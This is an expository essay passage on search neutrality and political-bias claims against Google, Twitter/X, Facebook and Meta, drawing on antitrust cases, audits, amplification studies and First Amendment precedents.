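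| This morning's column by the bill's sponsor | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Ranking by detail puts the official summary first, then the newspaper, then the sponsor. Ranking by links, on the theory that people link to pages they find useful, puts the newspaper first, then the summary, then the sponsor. Ranking by freshness puts the sponsor first, then the newspaper, then the summary. None of these criteria involves politics, yet ranking by links puts an attack on the bill at the top and ranking by freshness puts a defence of it there.

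Combining the criteria doesn't produce a neutral ranking, because the winner depends on how they are weighted. If all three count equally, the newspaper wins with 19 points. Counting detail twice puts the official summary ahead by 26 to 25, and counting freshness twice puts the sponsor ahead of the newspaper by 25 to 23. Even equal weighting depends on the judgment that a page's age matters exactly as much as its content, which few users would accept.

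Phillips-Brown considers two solutions. The first is to set the weights according to the searcher's purpose. This works for someone who wants the text of the bill, but many people search just to explore a subject, and that purpose gives no reason to prefer one weighting over another. The second is to choose at random. He imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. A draw among the six gives the Democrats a one-in-three chance of the interview. A draw between the parties gives them an even chance, but then each Democrat is twice as likely to be picked as each Republican. The newspaper must therefore decide whether it owes fairness to candidates or to parties before it can hold the draw.

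Some rankings are still worse than others, and a search engine that put a page about tax law above all three would be wrong. But several orders are defensible, so a regulator who demands the neutral one is asking for something that nobody can identify.

### How regulators narrowed the claim

Phillips-Brown also distinguishes between outside values that complete a ranking and those that override relevance, which explains where the law was eventually able to intervene. When relevance leaves the order open, some outside value always has to settle it. An outside value overrides relevance when it puts a worse page above a better one because of who owns it. An accuser can object to the override without knowing the ideal order.

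The FTC investigated a complaint of this type and still found it hard to prove. It established that Google had removed all but one or two comparison-shopping sites from the first page of results for shopping queries, and that the sites had lost a lot of traffic. But Google said the change gave users a more varied first page, and the commissioners found this plausible, partly because rival search engines had made many similar design changes. They wrote that "reasonable search algorithms may differ" about where a site belongs, and they did not want to second-guess a product design with a legitimate justification. American courts had also begun to treat search rankings as protected speech, which gave regulators another reason for caution.

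The FTC closed the case in January 2013 but told Google's lawyers that its decision was not a finding that no violation had occurred (FTC, 2013). In *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust*, Pasquale (2013) complained that the agency had failed to explain its inaction. When press reports in 2015 suggested that the commissioners had ignored their staff, three of them replied that the decision on search matched the recommendations of the agency's competition, economics and legal offices (*Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen*).

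Grimmelmann thought the FTC had asked the right question. In *What to Do About Google?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he compared a search engine to a hotel concierge. Guests may disagree with the concierge's taste in restaurants, but they have a real grievance if a chef has paid for the recommendation. On this view, a search engine may rank pages by its own taste, but it acts in bad faith when it shows users pages it knows they would rather not see and presents them as its best effort.

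For a while the European Commission seemed likely to let Google off almost as lightly. In April 2013 Google offered to label its own results more clearly and add some links to rivals. That settlement failed, and in June 2017 the Commission fined Google over comparison shopping alone. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release announcing the decision, reports that Google put its own shopping service at or near the top of the page, in boxes with pictures and prices. Google's ordinary ranking software applied criteria that demoted rival services, but Google's own service was exempt from them. Even the best-placed rival appeared on average only on page four.

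The Commission then had to show that position itself affected clicks, since users might click on top results simply because they are better. It found that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half, and that the first result on the second page got about 1 percent of clicks. Google staff had written in an internal document in 2006 that the shopping service's predecessor "simply doesn't work". Since the practice began, traffic to the shopping service had grown 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany, while certain rivals had suddenly lost 85 percent of their traffic in Britain and up to 92 percent in Germany.

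The two authorities examined much the same conduct but reached different results, mainly because they asked different questions. The FTC asked whether Google had changed its pages chiefly to shut out competitors or to serve users. The Commission held that a dominant company has a special responsibility not to restrict competition, and asked how Google's conduct had affected the market. Dominance was also easier to show in Europe, where Google's share exceeded 90 percent in most countries, compared with about two-thirds in the United States.

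Google appealed and lost twice. In 2021 the EU's General Court found that Google had favoured its own service over competing ones, "rather than a better result over another result", as SCL's *General Court dismisses Google's challenge to comparison shopping infringement decision* reports. A rival's results could never get the same position or display, however relevant they were. The judges needed to establish only that Google applied different rules to its own service and its rivals, so they did not have to decide which shopping site deserved first place.

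The EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. It held that a dominant company does not always break the law by treating its own products better than its rivals', but that Google had broken it in the particular circumstances of this market (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). Google had argued that its rivals were really demanding access to the boxes. That would have made the case much harder to win, because EU law seldom forces a company to share facilities it has built. Heimann (2024) notes in *The End of the Google Shopping Saga* that the rivals had never asked to be in the boxes and had wanted Google to abolish them. The court treated the case as one of discrimination. By then, the EU's Digital Markets Act had already banned self-preferencing by the largest platforms.

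Some of the old ambition for search neutrality survived in the 2021 judgment. The law firm Hammarskiöld reads it as recognizing something like a duty of neutrality, at least for a very dominant search engine whose users expect impartial results. The 2024 ruling gave this less support because it tied its conclusion so closely to the facts of the case.

Even the narrow rule proved hard to apply. The Commission ordered Google to use the same "processes and methods" for rival shopping services as for its own and left the details to the company. Google auctioned the prominent slots and bid in the auctions itself. Competitors complained that the fees were high and that Google collected them, as Fortune (2021) reported. Google told Euronews (2024) that the arrangement had produced billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services. Hausfeld, a law firm that represents claimants, argued in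 *EU Shopping judgment* that the 2021 ruling had removed any basis for the auctions. Years after the fine, the parties were still disputing what equal treatment meant for one type of result in one box.

### The charge of political rigging

In August 2018, President Trump attacked Google, posting that 96 percent of results for "Trump News" came from left-wing media. The figure matched a count by Paula Bolyard of the conservative site PJ Media, who had searched Google's news tab for "Trump" and sorted the first 100 results using a chart of media bias. The chart placed most large news organisations on the left, so almost any list of mainstream reporting would have produced a similar result.

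Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, pressed for a hearing, citing Google's nearly 90 percent share of the world's searches (Fleishman, 2018, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai to Face GOP-Led Congress Who Claim Bias Against Conservatives*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appeared before the House Judiciary Committee in December. Lamar Smith of Texas said that more than 90 percent of searches for Trump produced negative stories and that this was "baked into the algorithms". Steve Chabot of Ohio searched for his own health care bill and found nothing even "remotely positive" until the third or fourth page, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Republicans Grill Google CEO Sundar Pichai Over Alleged Political Bias*. Democrats were more interested in Russian disinformation (The Washington Times, 2018).

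Chabot may have described his experience accurately, but it does not show that anyone had interfered. If most of the widely read articles about a bill are critical, a search engine that ranks by popularity will put criticism first. To call the result biased, he needed some idea of how much praise a fair page would have contained. That amount depends on the bill, since an even split between praise and criticism would badly misrepresent the coverage of one that nearly everybody disliked.

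Pichai's defence also had a weakness, because engineers choose what Google's ranking software rewards. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, asked him why an image search for "idiot" returned pictures of Trump. He answered that Google matches keywords against the pages it has collected and doesn't "manually intervene" in particular results (Price (2018), in *Google's CEO Had to Explain to Congress Why Searching for 'Idiot' Shows Donald Trump*). Wacker (2020), a former Google engineer, disputed that testimony in *In Algorithms We Trust?*. In December 2016 the top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from a neo-Nazi site. Google at first defended the result as the output of algorithms that calculate relevance, but later changed its results so that the site no longer appeared. Most people would welcome that decision, but Google made it by counting accuracy as well as relevance, so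 pointing to the algorithm doesn't adequately explain it.

Narrowing the commercial complaint had made it viable, but nobody narrowed the political one in the same way. An equivalent claim would have been that Google applied different criteria to conservative and liberal sites. Investigators could have tested that with internal documents, as the European Commission did for shopping. The members of Congress instead mostly described results they disliked, and Congress passed no law on political neutrality in search.

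### What the audits measured

*The Economist* came closest to testing the stronger claim from outside the company. For *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (2019), its journalists searched Google's news tab for 31 terms for each day of 2018, using a browser with no history, set to a politically centrist part of Kansas. They collected about 175,000 links and built a statistical model to predict each outlet's share of them from its reach and its reputation for accuracy. If Google favoured the left, left-wing outlets would appear more often than the model predicted.

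They found no such pattern overall. *The New York Times* did very well, but about as well as the model predicted, and Fox News did better than predicted. Far-right sites appeared rarely, as did Daily Kos, which is well to the left. Results for individual searches leaned in both directions. The *Times* was over-represented in results for Trump's name, while results for "crime" leaned right.

This was a far better test than Bolyard's because it compared the results with an explicit expectation. However, the journalists set that expectation themselves. They measured accuracy partly by fact-checkers' ratings and Pulitzer prizes, so a conservative who thinks fact-checkers and prize juries lean left will see bias built into the model. The finding is best read as conditional on accepting that Google may reward reputation and accepting this measure of it. On those terms, politics explained little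 of the remaining variation in the results.

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments on how much a slanted ranking could sway voters, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The Americans used a mock search engine to read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone had the same pages, but one group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the rival first, and a control group saw a mixture. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20 percent or more, and many participants didn't notice the bias.

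The 20 percent figure measures growth in the favoured candidate's support, so a rise from 50 voters in 100 to 60 would count as 20 percent. The conditions were also close to ideal for persuasion. The Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates, had no other source of information and stated their preferences straight after reading. The Indian experiment partly avoided this problem by using real voters during the 2014 national election, but its effect was smaller. The most important limitation is that the experiments show only what a company could do with a thoroughly slanted ranking. Epstein later told a Senate subcommittee that Google's results might have moved at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He based that estimate on the laboratory effect and searches recorded from 95 people, which is very little evidence for a claim about a national election.

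*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), a follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues, found that a biased ranking shifted preferences by 39 percent. A warning about the bias cut this to 22 percent, and a more detailed warning to about 14 percent. Only alternating between pages that favored each candidate removed the effect, and the researchers likened this to an equal-time rule. Alternation worked because the contest had two sides and the researchers had already decided which side each page favored, but few searches meet both conditions.

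Robertson and his colleagues later studied real results in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), recruiting 187 people who installed software that recorded their results pages. The researchers scored each website by whether registered Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share it on Twitter. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ordering moved the average slightly to the right. The lean also varied by query.

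Their larger study, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), covered several hundred volunteers around the elections of 2018 and 2020. It recorded separately which links Google showed them and which they followed. In both years, people chose more news from sources that matched their own politics, and more unreliable news, than Google had shown them. This counts strongly against the fear that Google traps its users in partisan bubbles. It is less relevant to the Republican complaint, because Google could show people less partisan news than they choose and still lean one way, and a score for a whole website doesn't measure the slant of a particular article.

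### AI answers above the links

Since May 2024 Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the links for many searches. To see how these summaries affect what people click on, the Pew Research Center (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent. When it had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. The gap may partly arise because Google tends to write summaries for questions that a paragraph can answer, but many searches now clearly end at the summary.

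This weakens the reassurance in Robertson's findings. Someone who dislikes the first link in a list can try the fourth, and researchers can compare the links that person saw with the ones they chose. A reader who stops at the summary makes no such choice. The summary also blends several sources into one text, so auditors no longer have an ordered list to score. They have to judge the summary's wording instead, which raises the chatbot version of the baseline problem.

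In 2025 a federal court that had found Google to be an illegal monopolist in search barred it from exclusive deals to make its search engine or its Gemini app the default. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, points out that the ruling did not address how AI assistants present information or how visible they make their sources. Srinivasan proposes "assistant neutrality", which would require companies to let users switch assistants easily, show which sources an answer relied on and offer rivals access to search indexes on fair terms. The proposal keeps the parts of search neutrality that a regulator can check, but deliberately avoids saying how anyone should rank web pages, a problem nobody has solved.

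European law has a different gap. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"*, explain that the EU designed its Digital Services Act for content that users post and its AI Act for the safety of products before release, so similar AI search tools can face different rules depending on whether a tool is part of a search engine. They also note that a search engine can remove a bad page from its results after someone complains, but a company has to prevent a bad answer as its model writes it.

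Regulators have again started with commercial complaints. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was using publishers' work in its AI summaries without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went further in January 2026, proposing to require Google to rank results fairly, including in AI Overviews, and to give businesses a proper way to complain. The authority could check whether Google applies the same criteria to its own services as to everyone else's and answers complaints. But if a politician complained that a summary of a health care bill was too negative, the authority would need a standard for how negative it should have been.

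## Platform moderation and the meaning of unequal outcomes

People who suspected a social media platform of political bias could see which accounts had disappeared and how many people had viewed a post, then compare the totals for left and right. The totals often differed a great deal, but a platform can treat everyone alike and still produce very different results for two groups. Outcomes are unequal whenever one group ends up with more suspensions or smaller audiences than another, for whatever reason, while unequal treatment means responding differently to the same conduct because of a person's politics.

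### One rule, two suspension rates

In a hypothetical example, a platform has 10,000 Green accounts and 10,000 Purple accounts, and it suspends accounts it catches posting links to hoax sites. In one month, 200 Greens and 800 Purples post such links. The platform's software has no data on users' politics and catches 90 percent of offenders in each group, so the platform suspends 180 Greens and 720 Purples. Purple accounts are four times as likely to be suspended overall, even though accounts that break the rule face the same risk in both groups.

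Now suppose that the staff secretly favour the Purples and suspend only 180 of their 800 offenders. A Purple who posts a hoax then faces a 22.5 percent risk of suspension, while a Green faces a 90 percent risk. But both groups have the same number of suspensions, so an outsider who compared only those totals would call the platform fair. Anyone who wants to infer bias from suspensions therefore also needs to know how many people in each group broke the rule.

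### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four colleagues tried to estimate something close to that number for Twitter in a *Nature* paper, which MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises. They identified 100,000 users who had shared hashtags about the American presidential election in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to one.

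The researchers then looked at the news links these users had shared before the election. They chose 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories, and eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. To answer the objection that fact-checkers lean left, they also collected ratings from 970 ordinary people, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, this panel gave fairly high marks to the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* as well as *The New York Times*. It gave the lowest marks to obscure sites such as Before It's News.

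The median Trump user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden user, by the balanced panel's ratings. The Trump group still shared more when the researchers counted only the Republican panelists' ratings. Seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

This result makes the suspension gap useless as proof of bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter was fair. The researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended each account. Their study period included the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, so some of the suspensions probably had nothing to do with news links. The close match between the two ratios is also less impressive than it looks, since there is no reason to expect suspensions to rise in proportion to bad links. MIT Sloan acknowledges that the analysis does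 not rule out bias. David Rand, one of the researchers, said their point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

A conservative could accept all of this and still object to the rule. The balanced panel addressed who should grade the sites, but not whether sharing low-grade news should count against an account. Suppose that in the invented example 800 Greens and 200 Purples also insult strangers. A platform that punished insults and ignored hoaxes would suspend mostly Greens, and it would be just as impartial towards individuals. Whoever chooses between the two rules can therefore decide which group has more suspensions without treating any individual unfairly.

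Facebook's ban on shocking advertisements, for example, covered pictures of medical tubes attached to a human body. The rule did not mention abortion, but it led Facebook to reject anti-abortion advertisements about babies who had been born early and survived. The *Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019) explains that Facebook then narrowed the ban to images of visible pain or distress, or of blood and bruising. The original rule had burdened one side of a political argument more than its purpose required. This suggests testing any rule with unequal results by asking whether a narrower rule would do the same job with a smaller gap. The test works less well for rules on misinformation, because many critics of those rules don't agree that the job needs doing.

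### Facebook's answers to conservative complaints

Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, wrote that report because Facebook had hired him and his law firm to review complaints from conservatives. The company had already faced such a dispute in May 2016, when former workers on Trending Topics, a list of popular news stories beside Facebook's feed, told reporters that the team had kept conservative stories off the list. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Facebook to explain.

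Facebook's general counsel replied within two weeks. *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016) reported no evidence of systematic bias and said that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates". Like the 180 suspensions on each side, these rates do not settle whether there was bias, because the conservative and liberal topics awaiting approval may not have been equally newsworthy. Stretch also conceded that the company could not rule out isolated abuses or unintentional bias.

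Facebook retrained its reviewers anyway and stopped using lists of established news outlets to confirm that a topic was real and judge its importance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations* notes that the company's older guidance may have delayed or excluded popular topics that major outlets had not covered. Thune said people had played a larger part in choosing topics than Facebook had previously admitted. He welcomed the disclosure and said his goal was transparency, not regulation.

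In May 2016 Facebook stopped checking topics against established outlets, in order to look more even-handed. In August it went further and let an algorithm select the topics, with people only screening the results. Within days the list featured a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly, which the earlier check might well have stopped. Fortune (2016) observed that letting software choose would not settle the question of bias, and using software had not settled that question for Google either.

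Kyl's review began in 2018 and covered much more of the company's business. His team interviewed about 133 conservative organisations, individuals and lawmakers. Some described posts that Facebook had removed by mistake, including passages from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence. Some thought that a change to the feed's ranking in January 2018 had hurt conservative news more than liberal news, and many believed that Facebook acted against conservative posts more often. Kyl did not count removals on either side, so he could neither confirm nor refute this. His report did list concessions by Facebook, which had created an appeals process for most removed posts, hired staff to work with right-of-centre groups, and promised a range of political views on its planned Oversight Board, an outside body that would review difficult decisions.

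The report satisfied neither side. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook's Conservative Bias Audit* (2019). He wanted Facebook to let a trusted outsider examine its algorithm, key documents and moderation procedures, and to publish the results. MediaJustice, a civil rights group, complained that the report contained no evidence of bias against conservatives. The group had also criticised Facebook for starting the review while a separate audit was examining hate speech and harassment of people of colour.

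In most disputes of this kind, the accusers cite outcomes and the company cites procedures. Outsiders can see that a post is gone but not how the company decided to remove it, and a company with uneven results would rather talk about its rules. The Trending Topics affair reversed these roles. The accusers had worked on the list and could describe how people chose the stories, and Facebook responded with a statistic about outcomes because it was favourable. The usual pattern therefore depends on outsiders being unable to see how the company makes decisions and on the visible results being uneven. Hawley was asking for a way to let outsiders see how those decisions are made.

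### Twitter before and after its sale

A complaint about a post's reach, like one about search results, can only be judged against a baseline, and Twitter had an unusually good one. In 2016, when it began ranking its feed by predicted interest, it left a random 1 percent of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared these users, nearly two million of whom were active daily, with a sample of people who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter.

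"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" compared how many users with a ranked feed and how many with a chronological feed saw posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Zero amplification meant that a party reached the same share of users on both feeds, and 100 percent meant that ranking doubled its reach. Ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in every country except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. In Canada, amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour.

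When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both findings can be true because audiences overlap. If ranking brings each of two politicians 1,000 extra readers, their party gains 2,000 readers if the two audiences are separate but only 1,000 if they are the same people. One party can therefore gain more than another even if their individual members gain equally.

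Huszár and colleagues did not know why the right gained more, though they suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. Their results for American news outlets also depended on which of two published sets of media-bias ratings they used. A newest-first feed is not politically neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often. Still, the experiment counts against the claim that Twitter's ranking suppressed the mainstream right. In 2020 Twitter gave right-wing parties extra reach, and over the following months it suspended Trump supporters at over four times the rate of Biden supporters, so each side could cite a statistic to support its complaint.

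After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, later renaming it X, people on the left began complaining that the platform worked against them. Jacobin's *Why Is X Showing Me Ben Shapiro Posts?* (2024) described right-wing posts bombarding left-wing users and asked whether Musk was boosting those posts or liberals were leaving. The Washington Post's *On Elon Musk’s X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear* reported that Republicans were attracting far more attention than Democrats, but found no evidence of direct manipulation. In July 2024 the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, complained of the opposite bias, claiming that a "radical remnant" of Musk's staff was still boosting Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’* (2024).

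Evidence about the effect of Twitter's sale to Musk is mixed. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent after he endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. A gunman had shot Trump that day, so interest in Musk's posts would probably have risen without any change to the algorithm. In a study of about 900 users, described in a separate Tech Policy Press article, users' news came from sources slightly left of centre, on average, both before and after the sale. But that study measured only news, and much of the political material on X comes from activists and politicians.

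Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tried to explain the right's advantage. They used February 2023 data on the ranked and newest-first feeds of the same American users, and matched left-leaning participants to right-leaning ones to get a balanced group of 376. Right-leaning accounts gained reach in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts lost it. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 people in the newest-first feed and 179 in the ranked one. When the researchers controlled for each account's posting style, its verification status, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it, the right's gain disappeared, but left-leaning accounts still lost reach.

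They concluded that right-leaning accounts may have gained because they posted more agitating material and got Musk's attention, rather than because of their politics. The difference in posting resembles the invented example, in which one rule applies to two groups that behave differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which drew on the same data, had already found that Twitter's ranking amplified partisan and hostile posts. Stanford University (2026), describing a newer study of X, explains that this happens because the platform treats replies, reposts and reading time as signs of interest.

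The second half is less convincing as a defence of the platform. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice the number expected by chance, and 28 left-leaning ones, about half the number expected. If Musk's attention raises an account's reach and goes mostly to one side, a calculation that adjusts for it removes part of what the critics were complaining about.

The best evidence that X's ranking affects political opinions comes from an experiment in the summer of 2023. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. About 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations of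 Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 percent of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime and viewed Ukraine's president less favorably, but their party loyalties did not change.

Switching the ranking off had no such effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was switched off. That might also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which only switched the ranking off, found no effect on attitudes. However, people who had chosen the newest-first feed may have differed from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure.

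The study also found that ranking raised the share of conservative posts in the feed from 14.6 to 17.1 percent and the share of liberal posts from 32 to 33 percent. Someone who compares the two feeds will say that X favours conservatives, while someone who looks only at the ranked feed will see nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones and may say the opposite. The experiment shows that the ranking had a political effect, which matters whatever its cause, but not that anyone at X intended one. The ranking also helped the right under Twitter's previous owners, so Musk's purchase cannot be the whole explanation.

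### Meta's changes of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced it would replace its professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, starting in the United States. X already used a system of that name. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and the platform displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised simpler rules and fewer mistakes.

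This was a much larger concession than anything in Kyl's report, and some conservatives treated it as a confession. The Patriot Post's *Meta Must Do More Than Promise Free Speech* (2025) called the decision "a telling admission of censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the move towards freer expression but worried about who would benefit. It cited reports that Meta had wrongly suppressed LGBTQ+ content, and hoped the looser rules would not be limited to the most heated topics in American politics (EFF, 2025). After the second Trump administration took office later that month, the FTC opened an investigation into alleged censorship of conservatives (Efstratiou et al.).

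The new system may not reduce the gap that conservatives complained about. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes that X users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Of the 19,569 notes that raters from across the political spectrum judged helpful, about 70 percent were on posts by Republicans and 30 percent on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not outnumber Democrats in a separate sample of posts, but their posts may have attracted more notes because X's ranking showed them to more people. Greater exposure doesn't easily explain, though, why raters approved 10.4 percent of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts and only 6.8 percent of those on Democrats' posts.

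Changing a procedure rarely ends an accusation of bias if the outcome stays much the same. Meta changed who judges a post, but anyone who measures fairness by how often each party gets flagged will probably find the same kind of evidence under the new system. The Media Research Center complained about X even after its change of owner. Thune was easier to satisfy in 2016 because he asked only whether Facebook had misled users about how it chose the stories on one list. Facebook satisfied him by disclosing its methods, but other conservatives went on accusing the company of bias for years.

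## The legal grounds for regulating a private speaker's balance

Thune asked only for disclosure, but a government that orders a company to carry views it would rather leave out needs a justification that will survive a First Amendment challenge. American courts have accepted very few. Each depended on facts about a particular medium, and supporters of regulation have repeatedly tried to apply the courts' conclusions to new media where those facts don't hold.

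### Scarce frequencies

The most generous justification comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the case that grew out of Fred Cook's demand for reply time. Justice Byron White's opinion starts from the fact that two stations broadcasting on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may use it. If 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, the government must turn 90 away, and nobody has a constitutional right to a licence.

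White noted that the government could have made several groups share each frequency, each using it for part of the day or week. Instead, it took the milder course of giving the whole frequency to one licensee and requiring it to air other people's views on certain occasions. He described the licensee as a proxy for the community and said that the rights of viewers and listeners came first when they conflicted with the broadcaster's.

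The broadcasters replied that frequencies were no longer scarce, and the figures in White's footnotes gave them some support. In the 100 largest television markets, broadcasters had taken or applied for all 264 commercial channels in the VHF band, but 84 of the 297 in the newer UHF band were still free. White answered that the existing stations owed their lead partly to the government, which had picked them first, and that some room for latecomers did not cancel that advantage.

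White's argument needs both a shortage and a government that hands out the right to speak, because shortage alone would also justify regulating publishers. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1959 that almost every resource is scarce, and that people usually deal with this by buying and selling. Paper and printing presses are scarce too, but a publisher can buy them without asking the government.

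The justices called the broadcasters' warning of a chilling effect "at best speculative" but said they would reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage. They also declined to decide whether economic scarcity, meaning a market that can support only a few outlets, would justify the same duties.

### Why newspapers escaped the same duty

The Court considered something close to economic scarcity five years later. When Pat Tornillo, the head of a Florida teachers' association, ran for the state legislature in 1972, *The Miami Herald* printed two editorials against him and refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate to print his reply for free, as prominently as the attack and at up to the same length, and made refusal a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*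 (1974).

Chief Justice Warren Burger spent several pages on the case for the law. Its supporters argued that the press of 1791, when pamphlets were cheap and anyone could start a paper, had given way to chains and local monopolies. According to a report he cited, only 4 percent of large American cities had effective competition between newspapers. Burger did not dispute any of this, but he wrote that "however much validity may be found in these arguments", a government-enforced remedy would conflict with the First Amendment.

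In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), Chief Justice Burger wrote that a Florida law violated the First Amendment by requiring newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. Printing a reply costs money and takes up space that the editors wanted for something else. Editors who faced that penalty might decide that "the safe course is to avoid controversy". Even if the reply cost nothing, the law would still intrude on the editors' choice of what to print.

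Broadcasters had made the same argument about avoiding controversy in *Red Lion*, and the Court had dismissed it. Burger's opinion in *Tornillo* did not mention *Red Lion*, so readers had to infer why the two cases came out differently. *Miami Herald Publishing Company v. Tornillo*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, observes that the scarcity rationale seems to apply even more strongly to one-newspaper towns than to broadcasting. That is hard to dispute as a description of readers' choices. The best explanation of the two rulings is that a station owed its privileged position to a government licence, while the *Herald* owed its position to the market. On this reading, a company's power over public opinion, however great, does not by itself justify a duty of balance.

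### Cable and the bottleneck

By the early 1990s more than 60 percent of American homes with televisions subscribed to cable, usually from a local monopoly. Congress feared that cable companies would drop local broadcast stations, which competed with them for advertising. In 1992 it passed a must-carry rule, a law that forces a carrier to transmit speech it would rather leave out. The rule required cable systems to set aside some of their channels for local broadcast stations.

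The government's lawyers cited *Red Lion* to defend the rule, arguing that broadcasting and cable both suffered from "market dysfunction". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the special treatment of broadcasting rests on the physical limits of the airwaves, not the economics of the industry. Cable had no such limits, and merely asserting that a market for speech has failed does not reduce the speakers' protection.

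But the cable companies did not get the same protection as the *Herald*. Courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to a law that favours or burdens speech because of its content, and an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, to a law that applies regardless of content. The must-carry rule got the easier test because a cable company had to set aside the same number of channels whatever else it showed, and local stations qualified whatever their politics. Florida's reply law, by contrast, required a newspaper to provide space only if it criticised a candidate.

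Kennedy also reasoned that a cable company, unlike a newspaper, controls the line into the house and can silence a rival "with a mere flick of the switch". Even a newspaper with a local monopoly cannot stop its readers from buying a magazine or a paper from another city. He called the cable company's power bottleneck control, and thought government could act to keep such a pathway open. When the case returned in 1997, five justices upheld the must-carry rule, according to the Free Speech Center.

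*Turner* is a better precedent for regulators than *Tornillo*, but it supports only rules that let other speakers through a bottleneck regardless of what they say. A regulator enforcing balance has to consider what someone has said to tell which view is missing.

### Search results as protected judgments

The issue arose again with search engines, which operate without broadcast licences or cable systems. Search King, an Oklahoma company that sold advertising on highly ranked websites, sued Google after its score fell on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance. It alleged that Google had lowered the score deliberately. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the suit, reasoning that the First Amendment protects PageRank scores because they are opinions about a page's importance that nobody can prove false.

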